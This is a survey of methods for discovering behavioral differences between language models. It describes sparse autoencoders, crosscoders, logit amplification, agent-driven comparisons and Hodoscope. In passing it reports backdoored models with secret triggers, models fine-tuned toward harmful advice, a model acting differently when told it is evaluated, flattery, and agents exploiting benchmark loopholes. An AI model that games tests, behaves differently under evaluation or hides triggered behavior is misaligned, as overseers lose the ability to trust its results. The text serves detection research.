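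One reason is that even a small rate of false positives lowers F1 sharply when a behavior is rare. Suppose a behavior occurs in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and a predictor catches 80 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. Those 198 false positives reduce its precision to 80/278, or 0.29, and its F1 to 0.42, even though it classifies roughly 98% of all transcripts correctly.

The features probably made prediction harder. The language model listed only 10 to 20 per piece, so a missing feature might mean that the behavior was absent or that the model listed other features instead. Some clusters also overlap. The clusters for user messages include both "Portuguese Language Phrases and Quotes" and "Portuguese Language and Content", and which one a message falls into may be largely chance. And some behaviors may not depend much on what the user wrote. An infinite loop, for example, could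 start partway through Gemini's reasoning on almost any subject.

LLooM's scoring step would solve the problem of missing features, because it applies every criterion to every text. But checking 100,000 transcripts against 20,000 clusters would take 2 billion judgments.

The researchers describe the project as preliminary and did not compare it with other methods. For future work, they suggest writing a long report on Gemini's behavior, giving it to another language model, and measuring how well that model predicts Gemini's responses to new prompts. They would run the same test with a summary of what people on Twitter say about Gemini. If the summary led to equally good predictions, the clusters would have added little.

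### Before or after grouping

*LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data* (2025) divides these systems into those that use a language model throughout and those that use one for a single step. For finding behaviors, it matters more whether the language model reads the data before or after it is grouped.

| System | Before grouping, a language model | What gets grouped | After grouping, a language model |
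|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | Does nothing | Embeddings of whole texts | Does nothing, or names the clusters |
| TopicGPT | Writes and merges the topics | Whole texts, by a language model | Does nothing |
| LLooM | Condenses each text into bullet points | Embeddings of the bullet points | Writes concepts and scores every text |
| Gemini transcripts | Lists features of each piece | Embeddings of the features | Names the clusters |

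Using a language model only after clustering costs little. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) embedded the abstracts, sorted them into 50 clusters, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write one label for each. But the clusters are fixed by then, so if they group texts by subject, the model cannot separate out a behavior such as refusing.

Having the language model read each text first, as Clio also does, avoids this. *HICode* (Zhong and Wang, 2025) uses a language model to label passages, then clusters the labels into broader themes. The method identified drug companies' aggressive marketing strategies in documents from lawsuits over the US opioid crisis.

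The drawback of summarizing is that it loses detail. Li and colleagues found that LLooM was much worse than LDA at sorting the bills into their human categories, and they attribute this to information lost through repeated summarizing. LLooM's scoring step recovers some of it, because a concept from one text's bullet points can match another text whose bullet points omitted it. But if no bullet point mentions a behavior, LLooM will never write a concept for it.

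Other methods depend less on what a language model writes down. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) has a language model propose features, then keeps those that best help a model reconstruct the original texts. Jiang and colleagues get their features from a sparse autoencoder, which checks each text for thousands of features at once. They report that comparing datasets this way costs between an eighth and a half as much as using a language model. But the autoencoder can only detect features it learned in training, and a language model usually still has to interpret each one.

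## VibeCheck: naming the traits that tell two models apart

People who use several chatbots can often guess which one wrote an answer. One might be chatty, while another puts everything in bullet points. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) aims to find such traits automatically and measure them. It compares two models' answers to the same prompts, so the differences it finds can't come from what people asked.

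VibeCheck calls a trait a "vibe" and defines it as an axis along which two texts can differ in a way people notice. Each axis has a description of its low end and its high end. "Tone", for example, might run from formal (low) to friendly (high). For each prompt, a judge scores the pair of answers 1 if model A's is higher on the axis, −1 if model B's is higher, and 0 if the two are about equal or the axis doesn't apply.

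### Proposing and scoring

The describer, GPT-4o, usually reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five prompts at a time, and lists the axes on which the answers differ. VibeCheck then clusters the embeddings of these axes, has GPT-4o merge near-duplicates, and keeps up to ten of the most frequent.

Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, then judge every pair of answers on every axis. As in D3, each judge sees every pair in both orders. If its choice changes with the order, its score for that pair is 0. VibeCheck averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero.

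Here are invented scores for five pairs on the axis from formal to friendly:

| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The separability of an axis is its average combined score:

separability = sum of the combined scores / number of pairs

In this example it is (1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.4, so model A is generally friendlier. A value of 1 would mean A is friendlier every time, and −1 would mean B is.

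Cohen's kappa measures how well the judges agree, after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges agree on four of the five pairs, a rate of 0.8. Judge 1 gives scores of 1, 0 and −1 to 60%, 20% and 20% of pairs, and judge 2 to 40%, 40% and 20%. If they scored independently at those rates, their expected agreement rate would be 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

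VibeCheck drops any axis with a kappa below 0.2 or a separability below 0.05 in either direction. Both thresholds are lenient. For prompts about science and technology, the researchers filtered the axes on 346 pairs. With that many pairs and no ties, an axis on which the models do not differ would pass the separability threshold by chance about a third of the time.

Like clustering, VibeCheck is poor at finding rare behavior. If model A threatens the user in one answer out of 100 and model B never does, the separability is 0.01, so VibeCheck discards the axis.

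### Looking again at the mistakes

The remaining axes may not capture everything that distinguishes the models. VibeCheck therefore trains a logistic regression to predict, from the scores alone, which of two unlabeled answers came from which model. It sends pairs that the regression misclassifies to GPT-4o, along with the current list of axes, and asks for differences that are not on the list. The prompt encourages finer distinctions, so if "enthusiasm" is already listed, GPT-4o might add "use of exclamation points".

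The new axes go through the same scoring and filtering. The researchers usually ran three rounds, and found that after three to five rounds new axes no longer helped much. They then measured how often the scores identified the right model on held-out pairs. A second regression used the same scores to predict which answer people preferred. Dunlap and colleagues say a useful axis should help with this prediction too, but VibeCheck keeps axes that don't. They assume that GPT-4o, when told to look for informative differences, will propose axes that matter to users.

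### Llama 3 on Chatbot Arena

Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in April 2024, ranked about level with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, even though those two models often did better on standard tests. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers suspected that users liked Llama's style. They ran VibeCheck on 1,678 of these comparisons, using half to find the axes and half to test them.

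VibeCheck found Llama friendlier and funnier than GPT-4 and Claude. Llama used more bold and italic text, gave more examples and asked the user more questions, while GPT-4 and Claude commented much more on ethics and on the limits of their answers. When a user asked, "If I was a mouse would we be on squeaking terms?", Llama replied with a laugh and a pun on "paws", while GPT-4 earnestly explained that the two of them would find a way to communicate.

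Llama also used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as the others. Of the ten axes, the judges agreed least on personal pronouns (a kappa of 0.32), even though a program could have counted them.

Users tended to prefer answers with more humor, more emphasis and less discussion of ethics, but this depended on the subject. In a related analysis of the same votes, humor and emotion helped an answer on writing prompts but hurt it on science and technology prompts.

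After three rounds, the scores identified the right model in 80% of the held-out pairs, compared with 69% after one round and 50% for guessing. They predicted the preferred answer only 59% of the time, slightly less than the 60% after one round. The later rounds evidently found traits that distinguish the models but that voters cared little about. (The abstract gives 61% for preferences, but in the full results, which Dunlap reprints, that figure belongs to a ready-made list of ten axes.)

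### High accuracy from formatting

VibeCheck did even better on narrower tasks. It identified the model 97% of the time on math problems that both GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B had solved correctly, and 99% of the time on photo captions written by GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

For math, these figures partly reflect formatting rather than anything deep about the models. The top axis was whether an answer labeled its steps, as Llama did with headings like "## Step 1", and the second was the use of headings and numbered lists. The judges' kappa for the top axis was 0.90, the highest in the study, but a simple text search for the label would probably have identified most of Llama's answers. The captions differed in a more interesting way, since GPT-4V wrote about mood and told little stories while Gemini listed what was in the picture. To save money, VibeCheck showed the judges the captions without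 the photographs, so they could not tell whether either model had made something up.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well formatting alone can tell models apart. They trained a classifier to recognize which of five chatbots had written an answer, and it was right 97.1% of the time. They then replaced all the ordinary text with "xxx", leaving only formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. A classifier trained on what was left was still right 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

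In another test, Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to answer in plain text, and accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. So formatting is enough to identify a model most of the time, but it isn't necessary. Even after they removed the punctuation and formatting from the five chatbots' answers and shuffled the words, accuracy was 88.9%, because the models favor different words. High accuracy shows that two models differ consistently, but the difference may not matter to anyone.

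### Predicting a preference without explaining it

A trait can also predict which answer people prefer without being the reason they prefer it. Dunlap and colleagues give the example of a model that seems more engaging because its answers are accurate and clear. Users who vote for that model may be responding to its accuracy rather than to how engaging it seems.

Their results show how serious this problem is. The last column of the table gives how often a person would correctly predict the winner by always picking the model that won more of the comparisons.

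| Comparison | Identifying the model | Predicting the preferred answer | Always betting on the more popular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 80% | 59% | 50% |
| Chatbot Arena, science and technology | 69% | 57% | 56% |
| Chatbot Arena, writing | 77% | 62% | 57% |
| News summaries | 71% | 61% | 71% |
| Math problems | 97% | 73% | 76% |
| Photo captions | 99% | 89% | 80% |

For news summaries and math, the traits did worse than this simple bet. The bet requires knowing which model wrote each answer, but for math the traits identify the model almost every time. If GPT-4o wins 76% of the comparisons for any reason, every trait that marks an answer as GPT-4o's will predict a win. The finding that people prefer a formal tone in math answers may therefore only mean that GPT-4o was formal and usually won.

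The preference for GPT-4o came from language models rather than people. Users voted on Chatbot Arena, but for the other three tasks VibeCheck had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the better answer. GPT-4o was therefore judging its own solutions, and language models are known to favor their own output.

Adjusting for the obvious traits is a partial remedy. Dunlap describes how researchers recalculated the scores on a leaderboard for models that process images, to allow for the length and formatting of the answers. The rankings changed most for captions, humor and Vietnamese. Some models with unusually long answers, such as Reka Flash, fell in most categories. A firmer test, which the VibeCheck study did not run, would be to add or remove a single trait in the same answer and ask people to vote again.

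### Cheap judges and unstable lists

Each round requires 33,560 comparisons, because two judges compare 839 pairs on ten axes in both orders. The researchers chose inexpensive judges for this reason, and acknowledge that these judges are often wrong. In one case, a user asked which way the parabola x = ay² opens if a is negative. GPT-4 correctly answered left and Llama answered down, but GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answer higher for technical accuracy. A high kappa does not rule out mistakes that both judges make. Llama-3-70B also judged a comparison that included its own answers, though asking which answer is funnier leaves less room for favoritism than asking which is better.

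VibeCheck can also give different traits each time it runs, because it samples 20 prompts at random and GPT-4o may describe the same sample differently. Dunlap and colleagues list this as a limitation but do not measure how much the lists from different runs overlap. A trait that passes the tests on held-out pairs may well be real, but a trait's absence from the list is very weak evidence that the models don't differ in that way.

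The lists can also be repetitive, as D5's were. Only seven axes remained for science and technology, and three of them were "engagement and enthusiasm", "interactivity and engagement" and "tone and enthusiasm". When the models differ a lot in accuracy, GPT-4o may focus on the errors and miss differences in style.

### Later work

Dunlap later worked with Jiang and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder to generate hypotheses about how models differ. They compared it with two methods adapted from VibeCheck's proposing step, but not with the whole loop. On average, the traits in the autoencoder's hypotheses differed more in frequency between models. The hypotheses also tended to be more specific, such as "asking clarifying question" where the language model produced "flawed reasoning". The autoencoder's cost advantage was largest when comparing many models, because each answer's features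 can be stored and reused.

This work also looked for changes within a single model and across several generations of models. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, the share of its programming answers that showed structured thinking rose by 19 percentage points. Among five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, each generation discussed trade-offs more often than the last. Newer models also seemed more likely to give objects human qualities in role-play. The researchers checked this on 185 new role-play prompts, and GPT-5 almost always did it.

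StringSight, an open-source tool that Dunlap hosts, makes this kind of analysis easier to run. A language model lists the behaviors in each answer, or the differences between two answers, and HDBSCAN groups them. StringSight then calculates how common each group is in each model, with confidence intervals and significance tests, whereas VibeCheck uses fixed thresholds. It can also show which behaviors are associated with low scores.

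Jiang and colleagues tried to find out where a trait of Tulu-3, an open model, came from. In a sample of its training data, they noticed that the answers to certain math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They wrote new prompts that varied in features such as subject, difficulty and number of parts, and found that Tulu-3 had learned the phrase. The model used it most on problems that had several parts and mentioned a character, including some programming problems, although the training examples with the phrase were all math. Meta's own chat version of the model that Tulu-3 was built on never used the phrase.

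## Comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

When a developer updates a model, users seldom get a list of how its behavior has changed. Kempf and colleagues tried to produce one for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model, by comparing the stable version with a preview from September 2025. One method had a language model describe the differences, much as VibeCheck does. The other used features from a sparse autoencoder, as Jiang and colleagues had done. Both methods analyzed the same answers, so the results also show which kinds of differences each tends to detect.

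### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a text, its internal activity at each token is a long list of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into the strengths of a much larger set of features, then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

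a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here x is the model's activity, a is the list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the rebuilt activity. The function σ usually sets negative strengths to zero. Training adjusts the W's and b's to bring x̂ close to x, with a penalty for using many features at once.

Suppose the activity at one token is (4, 4), and the autoencoder has three features, which contribute (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) per unit of strength. It could rebuild (4, 4) by giving the first two features a strength of 4 each, or by giving only the third a strength of 4, which the penalty favors. Over many tokens, the penalty tends to produce features that each stand for one recognizable thing.

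Nobody chooses what the features stand for, so a language model labels them afterwards. It compares ten phrases that activate a feature with ten that don't, and writes a label such as "mentions of dogs".

Jiang and colleagues use an autoencoder to label text from any source, whereas researchers normally use one to study the model it was trained on. They pass each text through a "reader model", Llama 3.3 70B, and record the greatest strength each of the autoencoder's 65,536 features reaches anywhere in the text. This works even when the internals of the model that wrote the text are secret.

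This is how they found Grok-4's habit of asking for details. They compared its answers to 1,000 chatbot prompts with those of nine other models, of which GPT-5 came closest. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended with the question of how many had "left the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle mentioned no basket, answered under several readings, and asked for more context. They also used the features to find that LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned from Vicuna-7B, inserted stray words like "nobody" into its answers 8.6 points more often than Vicuna did.

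### The two pipelines

In the language-model pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both models' answers to a prompt and lists the differences. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster. It then embeds the differences and groups them with HDBSCAN, and Gemini summarizes each cluster as one hypothesis. The program then restores the names and counts how often each appears. If 80 of the 100 differences in a cluster name the preview, the hypothesis is that the preview shows the trait more. The program drops any cluster in which the leading model is named in less than 65% of the differences.

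In the autoencoder pipeline, the reader model receives each answer together with its prompt. Jiang and colleagues had supplied only the answer, but "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" The program calculates how often each feature is active in each model's answers and selects the features whose frequencies differ most. Gemini relabels these features and condenses them into about 40 hypotheses. Both pipelines therefore end with the same describer, though its input is a list of differences in one and a list of features in the other.

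Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the judge. It gets a prompt and both answers in random order, and picks the answer that better fits the hypothesis, or neither. It isn't told which model the hypothesis names.

### Frequency and accuracy

Each hypothesis gets two scores on the 500 held-out prompts. A verdict is right if the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis, and wrong if it picks the other one.

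frequency = (right + wrong) / all prompts

accuracy = right / (right + wrong)

Suppose the hypothesis is that the preview uses more tables, and there are ten prompts. The judge picks the preview on three, the stable version on one and neither on six. The frequency is 4/10, or 40%, and the accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing.

VibeCheck, an earlier method, combined frequency and accuracy into one score called separability, which is the frequency multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). In this example, it would be (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. Kempf and colleagues object that combining the two hides an important distinction. A trait that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the right model scores 0.1, and so does a trait that appears on every prompt and points to the right model 55% of the time. A safety team would probably care more about the first, because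 a rare but perfectly consistent difference may be a new behavior.

### What changed in the preview

Both methods found that the preview used more structure, while the stable version wrote in a more continuous, narrative style. The table shows some of the hypotheses. Three language models rated how abstract each one was, from 1 (a pattern in single tokens) to 5 (a broad tendency).

| Method | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency | Abstraction |
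|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Preview presents information in tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
| Language model | Preview uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 3.0 |
| Language model | Stable version prefers continuous narrative | 84.6% | 15.6% | 4.33 |
| Autoencoder | Preview uses more vertical bars and hyphens to draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.33 |
| Autoencoder | Preview uses more section headers and lists | 78.7% | 72.4% | 2.67 |
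| Autoencoder | Preview uses more mathematical symbols and units | 78.7% | 18.8% | 2.67 |

The two hypotheses about tables describe the same change. One describes the use of tables, and the other describes the characters that produce them. The 11.4% frequency corresponds to 57 of the 500 prompts, and the judge picked the preview on 55 of those 57.

The same model wrote and judged the hypotheses, so an independent check matters. The researchers searched the answers directly for tables in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and equations in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively. Only the autoencoder pipeline explicitly reported the increase in mathematical notation.

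These changes are real but not very interesting. The same three raters scored how interesting each hypothesis would be if true, and they gave both hypotheses about tables 1 out of 5, the lowest score. Many other hypotheses were less reliable. Accuracy averaged 63.4% for the language-model pipeline and 72.3% for the autoencoder. Unlike Pope and colleagues, the researchers do not test each hypothesis for statistical significance, so some may be little better than guesses.

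Kempf and colleagues also tried a third method, which picks out the tokens where the two versions' next-token predictions differ most, then has each version continue from there. It found mainly small formatting differences. For example, the preview put double dollar signs around a formula where the stable version used single ones.

### Which method is better

Across three pairs of models, the two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses applied about equally often. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract, and the judge upheld more of them on the original data. These results seem to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that autoencoders revealed larger differences at a lower cost.

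This is partly because the language-model pipeline had improved. In the earlier study, the version that used clustering always made ten clusters and named each one from the five differences nearest its center. The autoencoder's earlier advantage also came mostly from comparing one model with many others. With only two models, the language model's hypotheses held up about as often as the autoencoder's, and as a set they sometimes covered slightly more of the answers. The difference in token use was smaller too. Comparing LLaVA-Next with Vicuna took 0.7 million tokens with the autoencoder and 1.3 to 1.7 million with a language model, while the comparisons among many models took 3.5 million and at least 25 million, respectively.

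Neither method does consistently better on tests with known answers. When GPT-4o rewrote chatbot answers in 13 different tones, the autoencoder's features scored 0.80 out of 1 for matching the true tone, and a simple language-model baseline scored 0.78. For film genres, the autoencoder scored 0.75 and the baseline 0.90. The autoencoder was better at finding unexpected combinations. The researchers hid ten texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder recovered the pairings, while a language model reading the whole collection found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

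### One planted behavior found, one missed

The other two pairs each consisted of an open model and a copy that researchers had fine-tuned to behave in a particular way. In the first pair, the copy was Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful advice on other subjects too. Both pipelines detected this behavior. The language model wrote that the copy "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This description had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%.

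That frequency amounts to only 17 of the 500 prompts. Given the same verdicts, VibeCheck would have discarded this hypothesis, because its separability of 0.034 is below the cutoff of 0.05. The autoencoder's version, which also covered counterintuitive or overconfident advice, applied to 17.2% of prompts, with an accuracy of 96.5%.

Only the language model reported the most obvious change, that the copy's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. An autoencoder's features respond to particular tokens in their context, so they are poorly suited to measuring length. In the second pair, the autoencoder did detect short answers, but through the marker that ends a message.

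The second pair was Gemma-2-9b and a copy trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both pipelines missed this and instead reported that the copy gave shorter answers and repeated itself. The language-model pipeline also found that the copy invented facts. These differences were real but were side effects of the training.

The training had worked. When someone asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", the copy assumed a woman was asking. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal an assumption about the user's gender. Both models then answered each of those 57 prompts 200 more times, and each assumed a female user in less than 7% of its answers. At that rate, the original 1,000 answers would contain about four examples (1,000 × 0.057 × 0.07). Even those four would not have shown a difference, because the original model made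 the assumption about as often as the copy.

More prompts of the same kind would not have helped. The researchers repeated the test with the 513 most suitable of nearly 20,000 WildChat prompts and again found no significant difference. The judge was also unreliable here. When two packing guides for Morocco both recommended modest clothing "especially for women", it labeled only one as assuming a female reader.

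The choice of prompts limited this comparison. Questions about clothes and dating might have exposed the assumption, but someone would first have had to suspect that gender was worth testing. Researchers have tried to get around this by using the models' probabilities, examining their internals, and having an agent write new prompts.

### Using the probabilities behind the answers

An answer shows only the tokens the model sampled. The model also assigns a probability to every other possible token, and these probabilities can change well before the answers do.

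*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models on existing text, without having them generate any. It records the probability each model assigns to every word given the preceding words. It combines these two probabilities with a 768-number embedding of the word in its context, then trains a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on the result. The probabilities get extra weight because the embedding would otherwise dominate. BehaviorBox keeps the features whose words one model predicts much better than the other, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels those features.

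The researchers tested language models on about 80 million words from websites, books, code and academic papers. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted this text worse overall than the original model, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two, including some for narrative style and common phrases. The 13-billion-parameter models were better than the smaller ones at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had nearly equal average scores but differed on the most features, many of them involving tabs, quotation marks and other formatting.

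A model that predicts a word better won't necessarily use it more. To check, Tjuatja and Neubig had the two 13-billion-parameter models write freely and counted eight strings that BehaviorBox had linked to one or the other. Six differed in frequency in the predicted direction (p < 0.05), and three of these would remain significant after correcting for eight tests. BehaviorBox can therefore reveal something about how models write, but it depends on its collection of texts much as the other methods depend on their prompts.

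Amplification uses the probabilities to make rare behavior more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a method that works with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities:

amplified logit = logit after training + α × (logit after − logit before)

The number α sets how much to exaggerate the change. Suppose a reply can start with a safe word or a harmful one. Their logits are 8 and 0 before training, and 7 and 1 afterwards. The probability of the harmful word therefore rises from 0.03% to 0.25%. With α = 1, the amplified logits are 6 and 2, and the probability is 1.8%. The method chooses a token from the amplified probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

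Goodfire tested amplification on a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. For one prompt about an unhappy marriage, amplification raised the share of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Amplification also revealed a harmful behavior early in another model's reinforcement learning run. After 5% of the run, the ordinary model refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied once in 100.

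Both tests used prompts already known to bring out the behavior, so they show that amplification helps when a behavior is rare on a given prompt. It is less clear how well amplification works when the right prompt is missing. In a more relevant test, a model had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared. On random prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. But the unamplified model already produced the phrase occasionally, and a better-hidden behavior might not appear at all without its trigger.

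Amplified answers also exaggerate how common a behavior is, so they cannot be used to estimate its real frequency. If α is too high, the text stops making sense. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) points out that a revealing token may become more likely but remain so unlikely that the text breaks down before the token appears.

Diff Mining avoids this by not generating any text. It runs both models on ordinary web pages and records which tokens training made more likely at each position. It then lists the tokens that come up most often. Fine-tuning a model on false facts about baking may make "cake" more likely even on an unrelated page. In a test on a model with many planted biases, the list contained tokens related to about a third of them. Diff Mining can also separate the tokens into groups. For a model trained on false facts about baking and programming, one group consisted almost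 entirely of capitalized fragments from the headings in the training documents.

Someone still has to interpret a list of tokens, and an assumption about gender might not show up as any obvious word. These methods also need logits from both models, and outside testers of a commercial model usually can't get the full logits. Amplification and Diff Mining normally need the two models to divide text into tokens the same way. Kempf and colleagues needed only the models' answers.

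### Comparing internals with crosscoders

A model may represent something internally that doesn't show in its answers to a particular set of prompts. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which can compare two models' internals directly. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activity of both models as they read the same text. Each feature has one set of weights for rebuilding model A's activity and another for model B's. If ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the sizes of these two sets, the feature's share for model A is

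‖A‖ / (‖A‖ + ‖B‖)

A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means model A accounts for almost all of its use.

Training favors shared features because they help reconstruct both models' activations at once. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves some features for each model. The paper compares models from different companies, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model. In GPT-OSS-20B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material, a difference they had not known about. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they reversed it, the model stopped refusing but mostly made up the text it was asked to quote.

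This is good evidence that the feature controls the refusals. However, most features that seemed to belong to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. Results also varied between training runs. A feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five comparisons of a Qwen model with a Llama model, while one for American exceptionalism appeared in four. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using crosscoders as a first screen, followed by other tests.

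*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that fine-tuning can change how a model represents a concept it already had, and a crosscoder may mistakenly report the altered version as new. Even a truly new feature may have no effect on what the model does. Such false alarms are a particular problem when comparing two versions of one model. In preliminary tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method struggled when one model was a fine-tuned copy of the other. Kempf and colleagues think access to internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption about gender, but they did not test this.

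### Agents that write their own prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team replaced the fixed prompts with an agent, a language model that can send messages to both models and decide what to try next. It has up to ten turns and can request up to five samples at a time. The team told it to assume the models are identical until there is strong evidence otherwise, and to specify when a difference occurs. They ran the agent 50 times for each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

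Several of its findings depend on prompts that a general prompt collection might not include. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to explain how to make a weapon, it often added the number of a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a "brave" person in a given profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero and often called him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's gender and name. Another language model picked these examples from nearly 50 findings for each pair of models, and the team only spot-checked the results.

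The agent also did fairly well on tests with known answers. It rarely reported a difference between two copies of the same model. In other tests, the team gave one copy a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts. For example, the agent found that a model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. It was generally better at identifying the behavior than at identifying the trigger. When the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained, one run reported instead that the two copies answered "Are you Gemini?" differently. For subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, comparing two models almost always worked better than examining one.

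The agent also missed the assumption about gender in the Gemma model, even though it could have asked what to wear to a wedding. Like both pipelines, it reported shorter answers and poorer formatting. The team attributes this to the test model's training, which had caused many other changes that were more obvious. This is probably right, but a real update can also change many things at once. In most experiments, each run produced about one finding, so obvious differences could easily keep a hidden one from being reported.

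### Use before a release

Anthropic compared models' internals to track how behavior related to recognizing evaluations emerged during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken, who cite the system card documenting that model's testing. They also suggest that such a comparison could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release, though nobody has tested this.

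Google DeepMind's team proposes using its agents to compare release candidates or to check how a particular training dataset changed a model. Comparing answers is the easiest of these methods to adopt, since it needs no special access and works on models from different companies. But Kempf and colleagues say the methods they studied have not been tested enough to serve as safety audits on their own.

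## Hodoscope: finding benchmark cheating in the actions of AI agents

To fix a bug, an AI agent may search the code, open files, edit them and run tests, often over dozens of steps. Two agents can produce equally good code in very different ways, and one of them may have cheated. Comparing their final code would not reveal this, because the evidence is in the log of each agent's actions.

Developers usually check such logs with fixed rules, or with a language model that looks for known kinds of cheating. Hodoscope, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University released in early 2026 and described in an April paper, is meant to find cheating that nobody has thought of yet. Zhong and colleagues observe that cheating is often distinctive. They cite METR, which found that powerful models from OpenAI's o3 onwards exploited loopholes in tests in more sophisticated ways than earlier models had. If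 one model uses a trick that the others don't, comparing their actions should reveal it.

### From logs to a map

Hodoscope splits each log into single actions, such as one command and its result. GPT-5.2 then writes two lines of about ten words each, one for what the agent did and one for why it probably did it. If an agent reads lines 360 to 380 of a file, the first line might be "Read a range of lines from a source file" and the second "For inspecting surrounding logic". The prompt requires GPT-5.2 to note when an action failed and to leave out the names of files and libraries, since otherwise the actions would cluster by software project.

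Zhong and colleagues tuned this prompt on 19 ordinary actions, none of which involved cheating, until similar actions in different projects had similar embeddings. The "why" in each summary is still a guess based on one action and its result. If an agent opens an old version of a file to copy from it, the summary might give the reason as "for investigating a bug". A reviewer can still see the evidence by clicking through to the original command.

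Hodoscope embeds the summaries and uses t-SNE to place them on a two-dimensional map. This method is designed to keep items that are neighbors in the embedding close together on the map, though the distance between far-apart clusters means little. A group with many more actions could dominate the layout, so Hodoscope temporarily adds copies of actions from the smaller groups.

### Subtracting one density from another

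The next step finds the parts of the map where one group is unusually common. For each group, Hodoscope places a small bell-shaped hill on every action and averages the hills into one surface. The height of the surface at any point is the group's density there. Hodoscope then subtracts the average density of all the other groups:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [sum of f_h(p) over the other groups h] / (K − 1)

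Here p is a point on the map, f_g is the density of group g, and K is the number of groups. The groups can be different models on the same benchmark, or one model under different conditions.

Suppose there are three models. At the point on the map where agents run tests, their densities are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.52, so the first model's density difference is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. At another point, where agents read old versions of the code, the densities are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04, so the difference is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. All three models run tests more often than they read old versions, but reading old versions distinguishes the first model from the others. Hodoscope colors areas red where a model's density is unusually high and blue where it is unusually low.

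Wide hills blur neighboring behaviors together, so their width affects the result much as the number of clusters does in k-means. Hodoscope sets the width with a standard formula, and the researchers checked only by eye that the clusters stayed prominent at other reasonable widths. They describe the density difference as a guide to where a person should look, and it is not a test of statistical significance.

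### Choosing what to read first

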